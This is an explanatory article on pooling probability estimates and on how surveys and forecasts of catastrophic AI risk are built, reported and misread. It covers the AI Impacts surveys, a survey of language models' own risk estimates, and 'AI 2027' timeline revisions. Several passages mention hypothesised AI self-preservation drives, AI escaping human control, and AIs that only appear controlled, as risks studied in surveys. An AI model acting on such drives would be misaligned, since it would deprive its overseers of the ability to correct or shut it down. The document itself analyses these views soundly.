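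Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, both put the chance of extinction at 18%, but Ana gave advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving and Ben gave it 90%. If they learn that somebody has built it, Ana's estimate of extinction rises to 90% and Ben's to 20%, and the mean rises from 18% to 55%.

But if a panel had averaged their beliefs before the news, it would have given 55% to advanced AI and 18% to extinction, then moved to 18/55, or 33%, on hearing the news. The mean therefore depends on whether people pool before or after they learn something. Geometric pooling doesn't have this problem. When it is applied to the three possible outcomes (AI kills everyone, AI arrives and people survive, nobody builds it) and the results are rescaled, the probability of extinction after the news is 60% in either order. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that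 under certain technical conditions only rules of this geometric kind always give the same result in either order.

Geometric pooling fails a different test, because its result depends on how finely somebody has divided up the possibilities. Before the news, it puts extinction at 31%, although Ana and Ben both said 18%. If the panel first merges the two outcomes in which people survive, it gets 18%. The mean gives 18% in both cases. With geometric pooling, whoever writes the questionnaire therefore has some power over the answer.

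With three or more outcomes, weighted means are the only rules that preserve unanimous opinions and make the pooled probability of each event depend only on people's probabilities for that event. János Aczél and Carl Wagner proved this in 1980, as did Kevin McConway in 1981. But unless one person has all the weight, a weighted mean can give different answers depending on whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling, so no acceptable rule meets all three requirements. Genest found that two appealing requirements could lead to a "consensus" that ignored everyone but one member of the group. *Combining Probability Distributions*, published by Genest and Zidek in 1986, is a critique of this work with a long annotated bibliography. Yes-or-no verdicts are even harder to combine, because the kinds of requirement that lead to averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for verdicts,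 where one person's view always decides the result, as Dietrich and List show in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*.

Elkin and Pettigrew don't think the mean's failure is devastating. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and then learn that she did. The one who thought a win likely now has the better record and should get more weight. The same reasoning can explain the panel's 33%, which is the weighted mean with about 82% of the weight on the 20% from Ben, who expected advanced AI, and 18% on the 90% from Ana, who did not. On this view, the mistake is to keep weighting Ana and Ben equally after the news.

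A panel can also report the whole set of estimates, here 1%, 10% and 60%, instead of a single number, and update each one separately as evidence arrives. Elkin and Pettigrew find that this method meets every condition on their list, including several that no single figure can meet together. But one person with unsupported views can stretch the range almost from 0% to 100%, and the method has no agreed way to give that person less weight.

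### Evidence that people hold separately

Averages can also go wrong because they always fall within the range of the estimates. For example, three players are each dealt one card from a shuffled jack, queen and king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look only at their own cards, and each privately tells you that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%. The third player therefore has the king and is certain to win, but any average of the two estimates is 50%.

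For this reason, Dietrich and List recommend different rules for different situations. Geometric pooling suits people who have the same information and interpret it differently. If people have separate private information on top of a shared starting point, the right method is to multiply their evidence together. If the odds everyone started from are o₀, the formula is

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ) / o₀ⁿ⁻¹.

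The division ensures that the shared starting point counts only once. Suppose the three forecasters all started at 1%, or odds of 1:99. The one who still says 1% has found nothing that changes the odds. The one at 10% has found evidence that favours catastrophe by 11 to 1, and the one at 60% by 148.5 to 1. Together these bring the odds to 16.5 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If they had all started at 10%, the same answers would combine to 12%, and if they had started at 50%, to 0.2%. Surveys that ask only for people's current estimates don't show which of these cases applies.

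### Estimates built from steps

Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps, as Growiec and Prettner's formula does. When such estimates are pooled, the result can depend on whether the steps or the totals are combined. Suppose one person gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging each step first gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. But each person's total is 0.09, so averaging the totals gives 0.09. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the same two answers.

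The gap arises because the person who expects the first step gives the second a probability of only 0.1. If the first step happens, the panel should rely mainly on that person's estimate. Weighting the two people's estimates for the second step by their confidence in the first gives (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18. Multiplying that by 0.5, the average estimate for the first step, gives 0.09 again. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain, averaging can create a link between two events even when every individual thinks they are unrelated. Multiplying the two averages leaves out that link.

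The figure of 0.25 can still be the better one. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops a "premise-based" approach, which pools opinions on basic events first and then derives the probabilities of other events from the results. This makes sense if the steps are separate subjects, such as chip supply and international law, and a person's error on one is no evidence of error on the other. But if the two people hold rival views of the world and one of them is right, the answer is 0.09 whichever of them that is.

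Yudkowsky makes a more general criticism of multiplying steps in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, arguing that dividing an event into enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At about 50% each, the chance of surviving all six is under 2%, but Trump won. Yudkowsky thinks people forget that reaching a late stage should already have changed their minds about the earlier ones. He also thinks they are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100% and leave out other routes to the same result. The reluctance alone can greatly lower the final estimate, because ten steps at 95% multiply to 60%, but ten at 80% multiply to 11%.

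The criticism also targeted Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), and he discussed it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). In a reply that Yudkowsky added to the original post, Kaufman said that each of his probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far likelier than the others. Other defenders point out that the probability of several things all happening is the product of their conditional probabilities, so any error must come from the numbers people put in. Refusing to multiply is also a mistake, because it makes detailed stories seem likelier than they are.

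*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite bias, in which someone can make an event seem likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overestimating each. Ten routes at 10% add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one happens is 65% if they are independent. The estimate also depends on which outcome is broken into steps. The risk is 26% if catastrophe requires six steps with an 80% chance each, and 74% if a good outcome does.

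*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) compares two estimates of the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote it, had divided the risk into a chain of premises and arrived at 5%. A group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, went through the same premises and arrived at 1%. For the step in which AI disempowers humanity, they gave 5% and he gave 40%. For the step in which that is a catastrophe, they gave 40% and he gave 95%. The superforecasters' estimates for these two steps multiply to 2%, so their total could not have exceeded 2%, whatever they gave for the earlier steps.

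When asked more directly, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrived by 2070. They thought it was 40% likely to arrive by 2070, which implies an overall risk of at least 2.4%. This is higher than 1%, as Yudkowsky would predict, but the question covered another 130 years and described a slightly different event.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

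Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel out. Errors that everyone shares do not. Suppose each of n people makes errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is what you would get from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) fully independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, ten people are worth 2.7 independent opinions, a hundred are worth 3.3, and ten thousand are still worth 3.3. The ceiling is 1/ρ, however many people take part.

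People who estimate AI risk could easily make the same errors, because many have read the same few books and forum posts, work for the same few companies or talk to each other. Nobody can measure how correlated their errors are for existential catastrophe, because that would require outcomes to compare with the estimates. A survey's margin of error shows only how closely the respondents are likely to match the wider group of experts, who could all be wrong in the same way.

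The multiplication rule also counts shared evidence more than once. In the example where all three forecasters started at 1%, suppose that the one at 60% had read everything the one at 10% had read. The 11-to-1 evidence would then be part of the 148.5-to-1 evidence, and the combined figure should be 60% instead of 94%. Dietrich and List note that information known to some members of a group but not others requires a more complicated rule. In practice, somebody would also have to find out who had read what.

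Double counting can also occur when people adjust their estimates to account for other people's views. Hinton already allowed for the views of people who disagreed with him when he gave his figure of 10–20%, so if a survey averages his figure with theirs, it counts their opinions twice. A survey can reduce this problem by asking people first for their own impression, then for the figure they would act on.

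## Surveys of the probability of catastrophe

The most quoted figures on AI researchers' views about extinction come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, after similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. On the main question about extinction, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Other versions gave medians of 5% and 10%, and means of 14.4% and 19.4%.

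### The AI Impacts survey

Grace and colleagues looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 15% of the people at those working addresses responded. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people would not decide whether to take part based on their views about risk. They offered participants $50 or an equivalent reward, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

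Each person received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances". In the second, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

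All respondents also answered a broader question, in which they were asked to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The medians and means below are from AI Impacts' summary of the results, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

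| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming AI surpasses human workers | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more probable than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the mean answer was higher for the loss-of-control version of the question. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the answers to both versions were about equally spread out, the 3.2-point gap between the means is about three times the typical chance difference between groups of this size. A more likely reason is that the loss-of-control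 version gives people a concrete story to imagine, and detailed stories often seem more probable than they are.

The deadline made little difference. With it, the mean was 1.8 points lower, which could easily be chance, and the median was still 5%. Perhaps most researchers think any catastrophe would come within a century, or perhaps they hardly considered the deadline.

The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question was 9%, while almost the same respondents gave an average of 16.6% across the three extinction questions. This is odd because the "extremely bad" question assumed that AI surpasses human workers, which should raise the probability of disaster if it changes it at all. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably made respondents think harder about the other four. Some may also have counted a loss of human control as merely "on balance bad", which got 18% on average.

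### One survey, many headlines

Writers have reported very different figures from these answers. *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*, an article on the entertainment website BroBible, reports that over 1,500 researchers say "there is a 5 percent chance" that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. Grey and Segerie report a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a policy proposal, cites the 38% of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. The same answers also show that 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

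The policy proposal is the most careful of the three, because it keeps the condition that AI outperforms humans at every task. BroBible presents the middle of a range of opinions as the risk itself. Its figure of 1,500 people doesn't match the number who answered any of the four questions, but it may come from the 58% (about 1,560 people) who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. If so, BroBible misreported "at least 5%" as "5%".

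BroBible also leaves out disempowerment, as do Grey and Segerie. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), a defence of the survey's methods by its lead author, Katja Grace, acknowledges that this omission can mislead. Nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote about other kinds of disaster in their comments.

The median of 5% means that at least half of the researchers who answered put the risk at 5% or more. The 53% who answered below 10% can have contributed at most 5.3 points to the mean of 16.2%, so the rest must have averaged more than 23%. "The average researcher sees a one-in-six chance of catastrophe" would therefore describe neither group well.

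The spread is more informative than either average. The middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. Some people answered 0% and others 100%, so an analyst could pool the odds only after altering those answers.

These answers are now more than three years old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace described the results as "coming soon" in the FAQ AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025. In November 2026 a researcher comparing AI systems' answers with human ones was still using the human answers from 2023.

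### Larger effects of wording

In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger framing effect, a change in answers caused by the form of a question. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways, and Grace and colleagues report that the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. In the version that produced lower answers, people first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn an answer of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

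In the FAQ, Grace argues against the idea that the AI researchers' 5% means "very unlikely" and that the true figure is thousands of times smaller. Grace says someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many people also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if those were all failed attempts to write tiny numbers. Grace adds that nobody seems to have replicated the lightning result, and that researchers who had thought more about AI's social impact gave somewhat higher answers.

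This is a good reply to the idea that people typed the wrong number, but it is less convincing against the possibility that many people have no settled number in mind and are influenced by how the question is asked. The researchers' answers to the loss-of-control version suggest that this happens to experts too, though on a far smaller scale.

The median also varies between surveys of researchers, which is another reason not to treat 5% as a fixed fact about the profession. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 people who had published at two of the same conferences for the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome. Their median answer was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023.

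### Why experts disagree

To look for the causes of the disagreement, Field asked experts what they knew about AI safety as well as what they believed. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, along with some doctoral students, personal contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Of the 111 who took part, 87 continued into the last third of the survey.

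The participants rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the participants, 63% had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

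People who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

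The data give this only weak support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four people. At most about ten participants were safety researchers, but they disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated (1.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics) and they know the vocabulary of their own field, so these few people could produce much of the correlation.

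Worry could also be the cause, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most participants were unfamiliar with the term for why advanced AIs might develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but 51% agreed that they will.

Field also ran an experiment in which participants read one of four passages chosen at random, three warning about dangerous technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the same statements again. The passages had no significant effect. But only about 22 people read each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and people can't learn a subject well from a few minutes of reading.

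Other surveys give mixed evidence on whether people who know more about the subject give higher estimates. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant link between familiarity and initial estimates in a Harvard audience. The audience then spent about an hour in a talk, conversation and questions with Nate Soares, who argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Afterwards, nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, but the result suggests that estimates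 depend as much on what people learn, and from whom, as on how much they know.

Field's other main finding, which seems more useful, is that participants' beliefs tended to come in two sets. Some saw future AI as a tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and they thought its dangers were exaggerated. Others saw it as an agent that would try to preserve itself and might escape control. People with such different views can read the same evidence and give very different probabilities. This division also strengthens the case for using the mean to combine the answers.

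### The same question for language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, disagree much less. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question. Each model answered five times at each available setting for how much to reason before answering. The survey cost about $35.

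| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The table compares single human answers with averages of five answers from each model. Averaging narrows the spread, but this explains only a little of the difference. Judging by the variation between runs, single model answers would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, a quarter of the researchers'.

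More expensive models produced higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 13.2% at $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so one possible explanation is that more capable models detect more danger. Another is that they have learned more of what people have written about it. Kauk treats the result as a correlation and leaves the cause open.

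More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but it widened the range each model gave around its estimate. At maximum effort, the upper end of that range was 2.7 points higher than at medium effort. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for later ones.

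The difference between the models' 10% and the researchers' 5% does not show that AI systems think the danger is twice as great as researchers do. The models' mean is lower than the researchers'. The models also read a longer prompt, which described four possible causes of catastrophe, with examples such as engineered diseases and AI systems that only appear to be under control. The researchers saw no such list. Naming a single cause raised the researchers' median from 5% to 10%, so the list may have raised the models' answers too. Kauk used only one prompt, so we can't tell whether it did.

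Kauk mainly warns that the models "may thus convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". If someone asks five chatbots about the risk and each answers close to 10%, it would sound like five experts agreeing. But five AI researchers chosen at random might well say 0%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

The models' agreement is weak evidence because they learned from much of the same text, which probably included the survey and articles about it. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, all 241 of them would be worth about 1.1 independent opinions, according to the formula for correlated opinions in the previous section. Developers also train models in how to respond to sensitive questions, which could make the models' answers more similar.

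The answers might reflect more than this. Kauk cites research in which models predicted which questions they would get right, or described habits they had picked up in training. Such a model could in principle base its estimate partly on its own abilities. But even if it could predict those abilities perfectly, its estimate would still depend on guesses about how later models will behave and what people will do about them.

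### Rounding and non-response

People tend to give round numbers when they are unsure, and this affects the median in particular. In the AI Impacts question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. So about a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and probably most of those gave exactly 5%. The median will stay at 5% until enough answers change that the middle one is no longer 5%.

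Rounding hid a real change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. The median for the loss-of-control version of the question was double that for the general version, while the mean was only a fifth higher.

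An answer of 50% can also be ambiguous, because some people use it to mean that they have no idea, and nobody can tell from the numbers who meant it literally. This affects the mean more than the median. If a tenth of respondents wrote 50% for that reason, their answers would contribute 5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%, almost a third of it.

Non-response is a bigger problem, because 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part. That is normal for a survey of this kind, but if those who answered were more worried than those who didn't, the results are too high. The true median would be below 5% if people who would give at least 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else.

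Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias by comparing samples of people who did and did not respond. Women, people working in industry and researchers with many citations were less likely to take part. Seniority made little difference to people's answers. People in Asia also responded less often, which would make the published figures slightly too low, because respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10%. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that committed safety advocates were a small minority.

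The best evidence in the FAQ is that people who had thought little or not at all about these impacts also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken part because of strong fears about AI. This is reassuring, but rounding weakens the test because two groups with quite different opinions can both have a median of 5%. The test also can't rule out that sceptics stayed away. When AI Impacts asked people in 2024 why they had declined, only 12 replied, but two mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research.

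The view that the risk is 10% or more would be far from fringe among researchers even if the survey had a large response bias. If people with that view were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be 23% instead of 47%.

### Opinion and risk

Shendruk argues that surveys like these only turn "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number", and that a newer survey would not help because "a fresher hunch is still just a hunch". Grace and colleagues partly agree, warning that experts in a subject are often poor at forecasting it and that answers which depend so much on wording can't be a precise guide to the future. These researchers also disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, whatever it is.

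But a survey is real data about opinion. These surveys show that some people who work on AI do worry about extinction. Before them, people could claim that nobody in the field did, which would have been a good reason for everyone else to relax if it were true. In the FAQ, Grace also points out that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and argues that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

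Neither argument makes 5% or 16.2% a measurement of the risk. With 1,321 answers, the margin of error for the mean is only about 1.2 percentage points either way. If every AI researcher in the world answered, that margin would disappear, but the risk would be just as uncertain as before.

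## Timeline medians

Forecasters usually summarise their views on when advanced AI will arrive with a median date. Suppose Eva and Finn both give a median of 2032 for AI that could escape human control. Eva's middle 80% runs from 2030 to 2035, so she sees a 10% chance that it arrives before 2030 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2035. Finn's middle 80% runs from 2028 to 2060. (Each date means the start of that year.) A government asks them whether a safeguard, such as a reliable way to shut these systems down, must be ready by 2029.

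Eva puts the chance that the AI arrives before 2029 at under 10%, so she thinks the government could probably accept some delay. Finn puts it at about 20%, if he spreads his probability evenly between 2028 and 2032, and each further year of delay adds 10 percentage points. He would want the safeguard sooner, and he would want it to be cheap to maintain because he sees a 10% chance that it will sit unused for more than 30 years. Eva expects the government to need it by 2035 and cares less about upkeep.

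### Choosing a planning date

A planner who aims for the median has a 50% chance of being late. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs. Suppose each year of finishing too early costs E, each year of finishing too late costs L, and F(t) is the probability that the AI has arrived by date t. Putting the target back by a year saves about E if the AI still hasn't arrived, and costs about L if it has. Delay is therefore worthwhile as long as

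(1 − F(t)) × E > F(t) × L.

The best target is the date at which the two sides are equal, which is when

F(t) = E / (E + L).

This comes to 1/2, which makes the median the right date, only if being a year late is as bad as being a year early. If being late is nine times as bad, it comes to 1/10, so the planner should aim for the 10th percentile, which is 2030 for Eva and 2028 for Finn. A 2029 deadline is then a year earlier than Eva needs and a year too late for Finn.

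The formula assumes that the harm from being late grows steadily. If the AI could do irreversible damage as soon as it arrived, being a month late might be as bad as being ten years late. The planner should then weigh the loss from finishing a year early against the full damage multiplied by the chance that the AI arrives in that year. Finn puts the chance of arrival in 2028 at about 10%, so he should want the safeguard by the start of that year if the damage is more than roughly nine times E. Anything like a catastrophe would far exceed that threshold, so the sensible target is as soon as possible.

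Real forecasts can be as lopsided as Finn's. In 2021 Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", held views close to these: more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Someone with those beliefs who thought being ready too late was nine times as bad as being ready too early should have planned to be ready before 2036, at least 24 years ahead of the median.

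The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than the AI arriving in 2027 would allow, or if it depends entirely on that date and has no fallback if the AI arrives later.

### Dates from the AI Impacts survey

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for dates as well as the probability of extinction. Some questions were about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about when they could do every occupation. The table gives the combined forecasts from three survey rounds.

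| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

In 2023 the 50% dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart. This is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

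PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* explains the gap as "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation". But both questions were about what would be feasible, not when employers would actually replace people. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture all of a surgeon's or teacher's work, while "task" makes them picture something smaller. The data support 2116 as a headline figure just as well as 2047.

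Between the 2016 and 2023 rounds, the median (50%) date for tasks moved 14 years earlier, but the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027. A cautious planner using the 10% date would have had slightly more time under the newer forecast, even though the headline date had become much more alarming.

These dates summarize a group's forecasts rather than give a typical researcher's answer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 round, averaged all respondents' probabilities that machines would outperform people at every task by each future year. That average reached 50% at 45 years, but the figure was 30 years for Asian respondents and 74 for North Americans.

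The form of the question also affects forecasts. The two usual forms both appeared in a 2019 survey of researchers, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Some people had to say how likely human-level AI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others had to say how many years it would take to become 10% likely, and so on for higher probabilities. Anyone who answers "10%" for 20 years should also answer "20 years" for 10%, because both answers describe the same point on a probability curve. Yet Grace and colleagues found that people gave later forecasts when they were given years and asked for probabilities. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls such effects "huge" and cites them as one reason for making its own forecasts instead of relying on surveys.

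Some groups have no median date. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. A median of their dates would describe little more than a quarter of the sample. More respondents, 33.9%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, which suggests that many didn't see the two as stages of one development.

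### The "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. During 2027, AI systems fully automate coding and then develop into superintelligence. The authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. The year in the title was closer to their **mode**, the single most likely year, than to their median, but many readers took it as the median or even as a confident prediction.

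The mode, or most likely year, is often earlier than the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the remaining 35% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecaster sees a 70% chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

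Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started its first draft in January 2024, but 2028 by the time they published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author, says they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland, whose median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was then 2031, defended the choice in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. He said basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and that a detailed story is worth telling even if it is unlikely to come true exactly.

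The forecasting company FutureSearch helped to write the timeline forecast published with the scenario. Schwarz reports in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* that the company's median for a superhuman coder was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic. All their models had 2027 among the most likely years, so people whose medians were five years apart could put their names to the title *AI 2027*.

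One forum user thought it a bit disingenuous to choose a year earlier than the authors' medians. Another replied that using the mode is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The authors mentioned their uncertainty several times in the scenario, but they didn't add the note distinguishing their mode from their medians until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. By then, many people associated their views with the year in the title.

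The confusion grew when they released a new model at the end of 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. A reader could easily conclude that the danger was now about seven years further away.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to similar stories in the Guardian and other newspapers. The stories compared an old mode with a new figure of a different kind, and presented the new figure as Kokotajlo's view when it came from Lifland's settings on the project's website. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was already 2030 in April 2025, so most of the apparent delay in the coding forecast came from comparing different people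 and different statistics. The project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

The new figure in the newspapers was the model's output with every setting at its median. This can be far from the median of the model's outputs. Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, which gives a total of three years, but the chance that all three stages take one year is only 22%. The median total is 12 years, which is also the most likely total and means that one stage takes ten years.

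The same arithmetic is a problem for scenario writers. A commenter in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* understood Kokotajlo to have built the story by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. In the example, where the delays are lopsided, that method gives three years, much less than the most likely total. A scenario built this way could therefore be too fast even as a guess at the most likely timeline.

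### Revisions to November 2026

The AI Futures Project has published more of its old forecasts than most groups, so readers can follow two people's medians for AGI over several years. A year in the table means some time during that year.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
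| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The project's later updates concentrate on three milestones, the last of which is its working definition of AGI:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI |
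| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

In April 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In the next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates but said they felt somewhat more confident, because they had found better ways to estimate when coding automation would arrive. A more confident forecaster has a narrower distribution, which can change the 10th percentile, and therefore the best planning date, without moving the median.

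The large change came on 10 November. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. That speed-up also put the real world five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario on this measure.

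They then tried several ways to forecast SAR. "Research taste" in the table means skill at choosing which research to pursue.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Their main model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | late 2027 |
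| Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

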